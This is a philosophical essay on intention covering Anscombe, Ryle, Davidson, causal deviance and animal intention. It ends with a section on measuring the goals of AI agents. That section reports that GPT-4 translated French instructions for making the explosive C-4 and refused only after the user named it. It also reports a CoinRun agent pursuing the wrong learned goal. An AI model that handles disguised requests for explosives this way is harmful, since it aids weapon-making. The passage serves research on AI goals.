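Some of Ryle's analysis still holds despite the complaint. Davidson pointed out that if the man boasted from vanity, he wanted admiration and envy and believed that boasting would get them, even if he never boasts again. Alvarez concludes that when we state a motive, we say what the person wanted and that he thought his action was a way of getting it. In one of her examples, somebody gives a patient a lethal overdose because the patient has a painful chronic condition. The motive was compassion if the aim was to end the pain, but greed if the aim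 was to stop an inheritance from being spent on the patient's care. We would find out which by asking what the overdose was for, as Anscombe would, without first settling what kind of person gave it.

### Why intention is unlike jealousy

In §178 of the second volume of his *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*, Wittgenstein makes the same denials as in *Zettel*, then allows that one could call intention a mental disposition. But he says that the term is misleading, because a person does not find such a disposition in himself by experience. He contrasts it with a tendency to jealousy, which is a disposition in the proper sense because a person learns from experience that he has it. A man may learn at thirty, from how he has behaved at several parties, that he is jealous. The woman does not learn that she intends to photograph the garden by noticing that she keeps turning down invitations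 for Saturday.

Crispin Wright describes the same contrast in *Self Knowledge the Wittgensteinian Legacy* (2000). With honesty, patience, courage and conceit, there is no essential difference between how a person knows about himself and how others know about him. But Wright adds that conceit is partly a disposition to form certain beliefs, and that a person does have a special way of knowing what he believes. So a conceited man may know each of his high opinions of himself better than anyone else does, and still be the last to realize that they amount to conceit.

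Morelli (2018), in *Wittgenstein on dispositions as abilities*, finds three marks of a disposition in the same volume. A lapse of consciousness or attention does not interrupt a disposition, we learn from experience that we have it, and we acquire it by learning or training. Intention has only the first of these marks. The woman had to learn what photography is, but she did not have to train herself to intend to photograph the garden. Morelli thinks that Wittgenstein used "disposition" as a term of comparison, to show how knowing and understanding differ from conditions like toothache, and did not claim that they are dispositions of the person. If that is right, §178 offers a comparison rather than a half-hearted theory of intention. The comparison helps us see how intentions last but misleads us about how we know them.

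A defender of dispositions can reasonably reply that perhaps intentions are like abilities and not like jealousy. Abilities are arguably dispositions too, and people can sometimes announce an ability without consulting their record. On McGinn's reading, Wittgenstein's man who says "Now I can go on" with a series of numbers does not use his training as evidence for this. The comparison makes the woman's authority less mysterious, but it has limits. If the man tries to go on and gets stuck, we may decide that he was wrong to think he could, though Wittgenstein says this depends on the case. If the woman stays in bed on Saturday, we need not conclude that she was wrong on Tuesday about what she intended.

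### The fence that nobody painted

Later defenders of the dispositional view don't tie dispositions to character. Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that, roughly, a person intends to do something when he wants to do it, believes that he will, and has no equally strong conflicting want. He explained wanting largely in terms of tendencies to act, think and feel. More recently, John Hyman has argued that desires are dispositions, which we show by doing things to satisfy them.

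Neither view requires a disposition to be permanent, or even repeatable. A match can light when someone strikes it, but only once. A mousetrap is ready to snap only from the time someone sets it until it goes off. The modest man could, for a single evening, have been disposed to seek admiration, so Anscombe's complaint about Ryle doesn't refute these later views.

It is harder to say what the disposition is when the intention is for one occasion and the person never acts on it. One example is the man who decided to paint his fence and changed his mind before buying the paint. He could have had a disposition to paint it without ever doing so, just as a match that is never struck can be disposed to light. But we know about the match because we have struck others from the same box, and chemists can tell us what is in its head. We have no similar set of tested cases for the man's intention. The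 disposition cannot simply be to paint the fence if he has the chance, because he had the chance and did not paint it. Adding "and if he does not change his mind" makes the account circular, since not changing his mind just means continuing to intend to paint the fence.

The same difficulty arises for dispositions in general. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break if it falls. *Linking Disposition Ascriptions and Conditionals* presents a dilemma for anyone who replies that a fragile glass breaks *in normal conditions*. A list of everything that might interfere would have no end, but if we leave the conditions vague, the statement means little more than that the glass will break unless something prevents it. The defender can fairly reply that nobody doubts that glasses are fragile, so the man may well have had a disposition to paint the fence. But if a change of mind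 counts as interference, "he would have painted it if nothing had interfered" can't explain what his intention was.

People also have many dispositions that are not intentions. A man who quarrels with his brother every Christmas may be strongly disposed to lose his temper this year, and fully expect to, while intending to keep it. Audi can exclude this case because the man doesn't want to lose his temper. But Audi then has to say what wanting is without counting every tendency as a want, since the man has at least some tendency to say cutting things when he sees an opening.

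### Reasons one has and reasons one acts on

Many philosophers now prefer a successor to the disposition view, called the *functional* view, which defines a mental state by the job it does. Similarly, a corkscrew is anything that gets corks out of bottles in roughly the right way, whatever its material. On the functional view, an intention is a state that arises from a person's wants and beliefs, leads her to look for means, keeps her from making conflicting plans and, when the time comes, starts and steers her movements. Bratman's theory of plans is a functional view. The Stanford entry on intention quotes his description of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", where a pro-attitude is any state of being in favour of doing something.

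Like the disposition view, the functional view can account for what is true of the woman on Tuesday. She is in a state that would produce the answer to her colleague, the refusal to go to London and the photographs. But the functional view treats this state as a *cause* of what she does. Ryle denied that motives are causes, because he thought that only happenings could be causes and that motives are not happenings.

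According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s shared his view. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give the decision as a cause of the kneeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes A. I. Melden's argument for this view, which starts from David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect must be logically independent. A driver's desire or intention to signal a turn is not independent of his intentionally signalling one, since without it he wouldn't be signalling intentionally. Melden concluded that the desire could not be the cause.

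In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson answered Melden that two separate events can have logically connected descriptions. A burn is a *sunburn* only if the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still two events, and the exposure caused the burn.

Davidson's own argument starts from the fact that people often have more reasons than they act on. In the Stanford entry's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and thinks he can get one there, but he would also like a cream soda, which he knows Gus sells. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip. But suppose Larry went only because he wanted a haircut. The lecture notes *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”* quote Davidson's remark that something essential is missing if we say only that a person had a reason and performed the action. He thought the missing element was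 causation. Larry's desire for a haircut, and not his desire for a soda, caused him to go. The notes describe this as an argument that there is no real alternative to a causal account.

Anscombe can find out why Larry went by asking him and watching what he does when he arrives. But Larry might deceive himself about his reasons, as people do about why they visit a rich aunt. Davidson asks what makes one answer about why Larry went true and another false.

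The Stanford entry reports an attempt by Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon to answer this without appealing to causes. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. On their proposal, she eats it because it is healthy if she would still have eaten it had it not been delicious, but would not have eaten it had it not been healthy. Similarly, Larry would still have gone if Gus had run out of soda, but not if Gus had given up cutting hair. Löhrer and Sehon think these facts depend on how the action is directed at its goal. A causalist will say that they depend on what was moving Larry. The test also gives the wrong result if Larry went for the haircut today but would have gone for the soda had he not needed a haircut, since he would then have gone either way. Davidson's argument seems to survive this reply, although he has not explained how causing someone to act differs from causing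 his body to move.

### The climber who let go

Davidson himself gave the best-known example of the gap in a 1973 essay. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not make it intentionally.

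Asking "Why?" gives the right result in this case. If somebody asked the climber why he let go, he would protest that he hadn't *let* go. He could explain what happened to his hands by mentioning the horrible thought, but the thought would be a mental cause, like the face at the window.

Philosophers call this problem causal deviance. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. We can avoid counting this as an intentional killing by requiring the death to come about more or less as the killer planned. This doesn't help with the climber, who had no plan.

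The climber's problem can arise even when someone has formed an intention, and not just a want and a belief. The Stanford entry on intention describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he does not shake intentionally.

Anscombe discussed Davidson's difficulty in a later essay, "Practical Inference". Davidson had said that the reason must cause the action in the right way. She replied that he could only assume there was such a way. Whatever causal connection we found, we could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end. Her point is that we already use our understanding of acting for an end when we sort the right causes from the wrong ones, so this understanding can't consist in the causes.

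The usual causalist answer appeals to guidance. A trembling hand loosens in the same way whatever the rope is like. If the climber were letting go on purpose, he would pull his fingers free of a sticky rope, and would stop if he noticed a safety latch still joined the rope to his hips. Harry Frankfurt, in "The Problem of Action" (1978), also looked for the difference in what happens during an action rather than before it. His example is a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction. The driver may never touch the controls, but he is still in charge of the car because he is ready to intervene.

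Hyman answers by appealing to dispositions, which can help to cause something that does not manifest them. For example, a porter who knows that a vase is fragile may be so nervous about carrying it that he knocks over a lamp. The vase's fragility helped to cause the accident, but the lamp's fall does not manifest that fragility. In the same way, the climber's wish caused his hands to open, but their opening did not manifest the wish.

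These answers deal with the climber fairly well, but guidance does not rule out every deviant case. A neuroscientist might read the climber's wish and work his fingers for him, adjusting to the sticky rope and checking for the latch. The fingers would respond to all the right things, but the climber would not be the one letting go. If we add that he must be guiding the movement *himself*, we seem to assume what we wanted to explain. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out in full the right way for a wish to cause an action.

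That would be a serious failure for someone who hopes to explain intentional action in terms of events that are not yet anybody's action. The Stanford entry on intention distinguishes this project from a more modest one, which assumes that people act and asks what makes some of their actions intentional. The modest project can treat *carrying out an intention* as already understood. Anscombe's reply does little to undermine a functional view of this modest kind, but it does mean that we can't find out which state is the intention just by tracing the causes of a movement.

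### What the behaviour is for

If we need to know what an action was for before we can tell whether its cause was of the right kind, it may seem natural to explain intention in terms of purpose. On this view, when we say that the woman is going upstairs with the intention of fetching her camera, we are saying what her going upstairs is for.

Charles Taylor developed an account of this sort in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), mainly against psychologists who wanted to explain behaviour as responses to stimuli. His basic idea is that behaviour is directed at a goal when it happens *because the goal requires it*. The woman goes upstairs because the camera is in the bedroom and she has to go upstairs to fetch it. If her husband calls out that it is in the kitchen, she turns round because fetching it now requires that.

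An explanation of this kind and a mechanical one can both be true. Ryle illustrates this with a spectator who doesn't know chess and sees the board only between moves. He gradually works out the rules and starts to pity the players for having no freedom. The rules explain why a bishop always ends up on a square of the same colour, but not why a player moved it to one particular square, perhaps to stop a queen from threatening his king. Both explanations are correct, and neither makes the other unnecessary. So an account of the woman's muscles is compatible with the statement that she is going up for her camera.

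The purpose view also fits Anscombe's advice to look first at what people are doing, and a purpose, like an intention, is always to do something in particular. George Wilson has given one of the fullest defences of this kind of view, but the Stanford entry on intention raises several difficulties for such views.

The doodler acts intentionally but without any further purpose. Wilson can reply that she at least means the movements of her pen to amount to a drawing. The woman at her desk on Tuesday is a greater problem, because nothing she is doing seems to be for the sake of what she intends to do on Saturday. Wilson replies that a person who intends to do something later is always at least watching for opportunities or biding her time. This may be true of a burglar outside a bank, but it is a strained description of the woman, who is answering her email.

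Kieran Setiya adds that a purpose seems to imply certain states of mind. If the woman is going upstairs to fetch her camera, it follows that she wants to fetch it and thinks that going upstairs will help. This is to be expected if her intention is a kind of desire that works together with her beliefs, but someone who treats purpose as basic has to explain why it follows. And if the woman's purpose shows in what she does, it is unclear why her own account of it should count for more than a careful observer's.

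### Hearts, thermostats and a spider on strings

Another problem for the purpose view is that many things with purposes have no intentions. A heart beats in order to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, but it doesn't beat in order to make the noise. Larry Wright explained the difference in 1973 by saying that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. So we can distinguish the purpose of a heartbeat from its side effects, just as we distinguish what the man at the pump is aiming at from the clicking, but nobody thinks the heart intends anything.

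Thermostats come closer to Taylor's description. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating because keeping the room at 20 degrees requires it, and if someone opens a window, it keeps the heating on for longer. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that purposeful behaviour is behaviour that a system corrects by feedback from its goal, and they applied this to machines. But we would look to the householder for the reason it is set to 20 degrees. Taylor accepted that behaviour that fits a goal is an action only if the agent's own purpose brings it about.

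Frankfurt's example of a spider helps to separate these cases. When a spider walks across the ground, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern, with the same effect, the movements merely happen to the spider. The spider's digestion has a purpose too, but digesting is not something the spider does in the way that it walks. Similarly, it is useful that our pupils widen when the light fades, but a mechanism in the eye, rather than the person, guides the change.

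Frankfurt therefore holds that a movement is an action when the creature itself guides it, and that having a purpose is not enough. He does not say that the spider acts *intentionally*, a term he reserves for what an agent does more or less deliberately or self-consciously. This seems sensible, but he leaves it rather unclear what it means for a whole creature, and not some mechanism inside it, to guide a movement. The causal theory has the same gap, as the example of the meddling neuroscientist showed.

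Purpose is thus a wider category than action, and action is wider than intentional action, which for Anscombe is action to which the question "Why?" applies. A defender of the purpose view can say that an intention is the purpose of an agent who guides what she does and has reasons for it. That may be true, but much of the explanation of intention then depends on the agent's reasons.

The table compares this view with the other three on four points. The disposition row includes the functional view, which does better than Ryle's account because it can specify what a state is an intention *to do*. No view does well on every point, and the two that apply most easily to creatures without speech have the most trouble explaining why a speaker's word about their own intention counts.

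| An intention is... | Does it fix an object? | Does it explain the agent's authority? | Does it allow unexecuted intentions? | Does it cover creatures without speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a prediction** | Yes, but not why the object must be something for the agent to do | Partly, if the belief helps to make itself true | Yes, since a belief about the future can be false | Only if they have beliefs about what they will do |
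| **a decision** | Only by assuming it, since one must decide *to do* something | Partly, but not for things she never decided | Yes | Only if they can settle a question about what to do |
| **a disposition** | Not on Ryle's account; a functional state can have one as its content | Not if it is like jealousy; partly if it is like an ability | Yes, but it is hard to say what the person would have done | Yes, but glasses have dispositions too |
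| **a purpose** | Yes, though behaviour may fit several purposes | No | With difficulty, since there may be no behaviour yet to have the purpose | Yes, but hearts and thermostats have purposes too |

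## Intentions in animals that cannot state them

Anscombe says that cats act intentionally, though a cat creeping along under a hedge can't say why it is doing so. Her account, however, relies on the question "Why?", and in §48 she says that the agent's own knowledge gives the descriptions under which he is carrying out an intention. Since a cat can't describe anything, her account seems to imply that cats never act intentionally. Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, thinks this leaves her with a genuine puzzle.

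### The quarrel over "natural expression"

In §647 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what the natural expression of an intention is. He tells us to look at a cat stalking a bird, or at an animal that wants to escape. He has just argued that no tickle could be an intention, and the example of the cat supports this, because we can see what it is trying to do without wondering about its sensations.

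Anscombe says in §2 of *Intention* that animals have intentions but do not express them. She thinks we might as well call a car's stalling the expression of its being about to stop as call an animal's movements the expression of an intention. In her view, emotions have natural expressions, but the expression of intention is "purely conventional", which includes gestures with an agreed meaning as well as words.

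Mikel Burley has suggested that Wittgenstein and Anscombe use "expression" in different senses. A cat can display its intention, though it can't choose to reveal it. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, finds this plausible but incomplete. Anscombe claimed that intention differs from emotion in how it is expressed, without denying that a cat displays what it intends. Burley's distinction doesn't explain this difference, because a frightened cat doesn't choose to reveal its fear either, yet she would presumably still let us call its flattened ears an expression of fear.

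The difference is easier to see in how children learn to talk. Wittgenstein suggests in §244 that a hurt child first cries, and that adults then teach him words to use in place of crying. "I'm scared!" can serve much the same purpose as a scream. Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, argues that "I intend to go to the cinema" has no such counterpart in natural behaviour, and quotes Wittgenstein's later remark that there is "no cry of intention". When a child learns to say "Now I am going to throw", the words don't replace the throw, and if he doesn't throw, what he said was false.

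In *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, Gustafsson (2012) distinguishes behaviour that is itself a step towards the goal from utterances, which typically are not. The cat gets nearer to the bird by creeping under the hedge, but the woman on the stairs gets no nearer to her camera by saying that she is going to fetch it. This explains the comparison with the car, since stalling is already part of coming to a stop. It also explains why an action can't be a lie in the way a statement can. If a man walks towards a museum to make someone think he is going there, his walk is itself a step towards deceiving her.

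Charles Taylor defended Wittgenstein by saying that the natural expression of wanting something is trying to get it. Anscombe says nearly the same in §36, where she calls trying to get a thing the "primitive sign" of wanting it, so the disagreement is partly about a word. Richter admits that Wittgenstein used the phrase only once and that it is not known to have misled anyone. In an earlier draft, *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals* (2017), he thought there might be no need to take sides, but he later sided with Anscombe. Her wording does have one advantage, since saying that the stalking *expresses* an intention may tempt us to look for the intention behind the stalking.

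### Answering for the cat

In §47 Anscombe says that the term "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, and she applies this to animals. We ask why the cat is crouching and slinking, and we answer, "It's stalking that bird; see, its eye is fixed on it." This is the same question "Why?" that we ask about human actions, except that we answer it ourselves. "Stalking a bird" describes the further thing the cat is doing in crouching and slinking, just as "filling the tank" describes the further thing the man is doing in pumping.

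She adds that the wider description is not enough, because it also matters that the cat perceives the bird and what the cat does if it catches the bird. In her §36 example, which has the same two elements, a dog smells meat behind a door and scratches round the edges. It is trying to get to the meat, and it knows, or at least has the opinion, that the meat is there.

An animal can intend something under a description without having that description in its head. In "Under a Description" Anscombe imagines a bird landing on a twig to peck at some seed, where the twig has been smeared with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. The bird meant to land on the twig but not in the bird-lime, although there was only one landing. Critics had asked how a creature without language could intend anything under a description. Anscombe replied that they seemed to imagine the description written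 into something inside the agent. We supply the description, and it is correct if it fits what the bird was after.

The cat differs from a heart, which has a function but no intention, partly because the cat perceives the bird. Marcus argues that the cat slinks when it could scramble, and takes a route that keeps it out of the bird's sight, *because* it is stalking, so it must also know that it is stalking, and know this practically, without observing itself. Aucouturier denies that animals have practical knowledge. Anscombe's text doesn't quite settle the matter, since §47 says only that the cat cannot express any knowledge of its own action. Marcus's argument is also open to doubt, because although the cat has to know where the bird is and perhaps which way the bird is looking, it is less obvious that the cat has to know anything about its own stalking.

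### Which description fits

Suppose the cat is creeping across a garden towards a robin. It is also heading for the gate, flattening some seedlings and alarming a blackbird. All these descriptions are true. We can't ask the cat which it would accept, but we can watch what it does when something changes.

| What happens | What the cat does | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The robin hops to the left | It turns left | It is after the robin and not making for the gate |
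| A wheelbarrow blocks the way | It goes round, keeping low | It is not just running through a fixed routine |
| The robin slips behind a flowerpot | It waits, watching the pot | It is not merely reacting to the sight of the robin |
| There are no seedlings on its route | It creeps along just the same | It wasn't trying to flatten them |
| It catches the robin | It stops creeping and bites | It wanted to catch the robin, not just follow it |

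The cat's waiting is particularly good evidence of its intention. *From Practical Knowledge to Forms of Life* (Castañón Schroder, 2025) retells a similar case that John Searle used against Davidson. A bird hides in a tree, and the cat can no longer see or smell it but stays poised to attack. Searle thinks we can't make sense of this unless the cat wants the bird and believes it is still up there.

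Stopping is also good evidence, though weaker by itself, because a cat may stop when tired. Richter describes a bird that flies to a twig, moves along it until it reaches some seed, and pecks. The seed is the bird's end in both senses, since it is where the bird stops and what it was after.

Bennett's *Thoughtful Brutes* (1988) treats quick and fine adjustment to circumstances as the only mark of intentional behaviour, and shows how hard such adjustment can be to establish. Peter Marler's team at Rockefeller University found that a cockerel that saw an apparent predator was most likely to give an alarm call if the next cage held a female of its own species. It was less likely to call if the cage held a male, and almost never did if the cage was empty or held a bird of another species. The cockerel seems to have been warning the hen, but Marler told Bennett that it could see into the next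 cage at the time, so the call might be a fixed response to seeing a predator and a hen together.

Bennett asked what the cockerel would do if it had only indirect evidence of a hen. If it could learn from experience that some new sign meant a hen was there, and began to call when it noticed the sign, that would count in favour of an intention. He guessed that it would not be so flexible. The same test could apply to the cat, which might learn that the rattle of a feeder means birds are coming and take up its position before any arrive. A thermostat also persists until it succeeds and then stops, but it can't learn a new sign that the room is cold.

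### One form of intention or two

Since an animal can't correct us, we might be reading our own ideas into it. Gustafsson thinks that Moran and Stone, who stress the verbal expression of intention, are open to this charge. They say that a cat's movements indicate only what it goes on to do. But a bird that lands in lime and a dog that barks up an empty tree have both made mistakes, though neither has stated an intention that its behaviour fails to match.

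In *Anscombe's Bird, Wittgenstein's Cat* (2016), Gustafsson looks to biology for the missing standard. On his reading of Anscombe, we can attribute to the bird an intention to peck at the seed because pecking at seed is good for birds of its kind. An animal's intentions are settled by its surroundings and by what is good for its kind, whereas people can use language to set their own goals. He thinks human and animal intentions have substantially different forms, but that the word "intention" is not simply ambiguous between them.

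Richter accepts the criticism of Moran and Stone but not its appeal to biology. A dog can plainly be trying to catch a ball, although this does dogs no particular good, or trying to eat chocolate, which can poison it. An unintended description also need not pick out something harmful. Someone may draw money from the nearest cash machine without knowing that it was the second ever installed in the city, and come to no harm. Richter says that to find out what an animal intends, we should first of all look and see. He also doubts that Anscombe recognised two forms of intention, since she says that the bird's not being a language-user "has no bearing" on the question. He thinks that animals and people both have intentions, and that people can also express theirs.

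The examples of the ball and the chocolate seem to refute the idea that an animal can only intend what is good for its kind. But what we can see in an animal's behaviour often depends on what we know about the animal. Castañón Schroder points out that a change of colour may be camouflage or a signal in a chameleon, while in some amphibians it mainly regulates temperature. Similarly, someone who had never met a dog might take its growling in a tug-of-war for an attack. Knowing about the species helps us tell what an animal wants, even if the animal sometimes wants something bad for it.

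Marcus gives the better argument for a difference in form. A person can decide to catch a mouse and put off acting, whereas a cat's aim exists only in what it does, though this includes hiding, waiting and struggling against someone holding it back.

People can also keep an aim while acting against it. In Marcus's example, Alan must hand in his dissertation in the morning to get the job he has always wanted. In despair, he pours coffee over the laptop that holds the only copy. Plausibly, he still wants the job and knows he has just ruined his chances. By contrast, if a cat fails to do what it believes it must do to catch a bird, Marcus thinks we have to say that it isn't trying to catch the bird. The cat may waver between two aims, but it can't keep one while acting wholly on the other. This difference is compatible with Richter's view that "intends" means the same for people and animals,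 because it concerns what creatures with language can do with their intentions.

### Does thought require language?

Gustafsson, Richter and Marcus all accept that a cat can want a bird and know where it is. Davidson would not. He argues in "Rational Animals" (1982) roughly as follows:

1. Acting intentionally requires beliefs and desires.
2. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, and so understand that a belief can be true or false.
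3. That requires the idea of an objective world, which may not be as one takes it to be.
4. Only creatures that communicate in language have this idea, because they interpret one another and compare their views of a shared world.
5. So a creature without language has no beliefs and does not act intentionally.

Davidson allows that we may go on explaining what animals do by attributing beliefs to them, but he denies that they have any.

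The second step is the most doubtful. Searle replies that an animal needs only some way of telling whether the world is as it wants it to be, and doesn't have to think about truth. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, considers several possible meanings of "the concept of belief" and argues that under each one some premise is false. She also points out that Davidson would not refuse to attribute beliefs to a silent person, so he needs an independent reason to disregard the behaviour of animals, and she doesn't find one.

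Anscombe tries to stay out of this dispute. She says we can call the bird's landing intentional under one description and not under another without saying anything about the bird's beliefs. But in §36 and §47 she relies on what the dog and the cat know, so she can't avoid the question altogether.

At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that animals are full agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Helen Steward appeals to evidence that children recognise agents before they attribute beliefs to anyone, which suggests that our basic notion of an agent does not include acting for reasons. Others note that people often act from habit, without deliberating, so a standard strict enough to exclude cats would also exclude much of what people do. The encyclopedia calls scepticism about animal agency "moribund". That verdict is fair, but a cat can be a full agent and still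 be unable to have some of the intentions people have.

### Oldest trees and next Tuesday

Another of Davidson's arguments used a story from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog barks up the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, it is hard to see what the dog could do to show whether it thought the cat had gone up the oldest tree.

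This limits what we can say about the dog's thoughts, but it doesn't show that the dog has none. Behaviour supports one description over another only if the animal can tell the difference and the difference affects what it does. If the cat in the garden stalks robins and ignores sparrows, we have some reason to say that it is after a robin. If it treats them alike, the evidence doesn't support a description as specific as "a robin". We can still say that the dog is barking up the oldest tree, as Anscombe's witness could say that the man had aimed at his father, provided we don't mean that the dog thinks of the tree as the oldest.

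A person's intention may also be indeterminate, as when Oedipus intends to marry without intending any particular number of guests. But we could ask him whether he had a number in mind, whereas there may be nothing more to find out about what the dog intends.

The intentions we can attribute to an animal are also limited in time. Wittgenstein says in §650 of the *Investigations* that a dog can be afraid its master will beat it, but not afraid that he will beat it tomorrow. Likewise, a cat can wait by a mousehole, but nothing it does today could show that it intends to catch a mouse next Tuesday. The limit may not be the same for every species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kaufmann's argument that chimpanzees plan well enough to meet Bratman's conditions for a planning agent, and Marcus leaves open which animals fall on which side of his line. If an animal prepared a tool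 now and used it only later, we would have some present behaviour to base the attribution on. It still could not intend to use the tool next Tuesday, because that requires a calendar.

Even when the evidence is good, some ordinary questions about an animal's intentions have no clear answer. Suppose the cat creeps halfway across the lawn, then walks past the robin and lies down in the sun. It may have given up on the robin, or it may have been heading for the warm spot all along. If the woman had walked past her camera, her husband could have asked her whether she had changed her mind.

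## Defining and measuring the goals of artificial agents

Someone watching a chess program move a bishop might say that the program wants to protect its queen. She may know nothing about its code, but assuming it has this goal helps her predict what it will do if its opponent attacks the queen again. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behavior the *intentional stance*. One assumes that a system has certain beliefs and goals, works out what it would be rational for such a system to do, and expects it to do that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is like. Some philosophers think instead that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than behaving in a way that those beliefs and goals explain well.

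On either view, the stance needs an object, just as the verb "intend" does. We can't predict anything from "the program wants" until we add what it wants. Researchers who study AI systems usually add this themselves, by proposing an outcome and checking whether the system's behaviour fits it.

### Would it still act if the outcome came anyway?

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention *with which* an agent acts, leaving aside intentional action and intentions for the future. Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer have a reason to act once something else guaranteed that outcome. For example, Alice would no longer want to water her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

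The exact definition compares the agent's *policy* π, the rule that fixes what it does in each situation, with an alternative policy π̂ that it could have followed. A *setting* is one way in which circumstances outside the agent's control might turn out. An agent that follows π intentionally causes an outcome O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and for each outcome in Y there is a set of settings. The settings for O include e. (W stands for all these sets of settings together.)
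2. For some alternative policy π̂, E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W].
3. No smaller choice of outcomes or settings would satisfy condition 2.

U is the agent's total utility and E is the average it expects. "Y fixed in W" means that in those settings the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have under π, even though the agent follows π̂. The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about what causes what, even if they are false.

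In one of the paper's examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The paper gives no numbers, but suppose Bob values the payment at 10, the loss of his garage at -4, and the loss of Alice's car, which he regrets, at -1.

| What Bob does | What happens | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the fire | The garage and the car burn, and the insurer pays | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |
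| Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing | The insurer pays anyway | 10 |
| Nothing | The car burns anyway | −1 |
| Nothing | The garage burns anyway, with the car beside it, and the insurer pays | 5 |

If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would do better to leave the garage alone (10 against 5), so he intends to get the payment. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire (5 against −1), so he does not intend to destroy the car. If both were going to happen anyway, he would get 9 for doing nothing, which satisfies condition 2, but condition 3 excludes the car because the payment is enough by itself. He also intends the garage to burn (last row), because if it burned without his help, he would be just as well off and would have no reason to light the match.

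Condition 3 also deals with people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and the charity also sends her its newsletter. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so that giving is worth 3 overall. If she would get one benefit anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 2, and she would still give. If she would get any two anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4, and she would not give. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. The newsletter adds nothing to any pair, so she does not intend to receive it.

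Ward and colleagues cite *Intention* only to show that philosophers have no agreed definition of intention, and do not compare their test with Anscombe's. But their test is nearly the reverse of the one in §22. Anscombe asks whether the agent accepts that the outcome won't happen if he acts, while they ask what he would do if it were going to happen without him. Her test could not rule out that the man at the pump was pumping in order to wear out his shoes. Theirs can, because he would go on pumping even if his shoes were about to fall apart anyway. Their test also helps with the man who says he is only doing his job. If the household were certain to die that day of something else, a willing poisoner could go home, but a man who only wanted his wages would keep pumping.

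The definition has more trouble with loss of control. In another of the paper's examples, long discussed by philosophers, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues say that Louis did not intend this death because he did not know who the pedestrian was. That can't be the whole explanation, because even if Louis had recognised his uncle a moment before his nerves made him swerve, he would not have killed him intentionally. Louis is like Davidson's climber, whose grip loosened at the thought of letting go. The definition starts from a policy that the agent has chosen, so it cannot represent a movement caused by the agent's nerves.

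### Coins, bananas and explosives

We can't look up an AI system's utilities and beliefs as we did Bob's. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second, behavioural definition, under which a system intends an outcome if it acts differently when someone fixes that outcome in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system acts optimally no matter what someone changes in its surroundings, and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

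They applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it was running. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, stopped heading for the end when it found the coin in front of it. By this test, only the second agent intended to get the coin, though the two would have looked the same on levels with the coin at the far right.

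Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and that newer models have since replaced. These were single demonstrations. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that it intended to get him to seek help. In another conversation, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana and continued if he had mentioned an apple.

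A third demonstration went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that in the first conversation GPT-4 *intended* to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have known all along, and the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, which would mean its goals changed.

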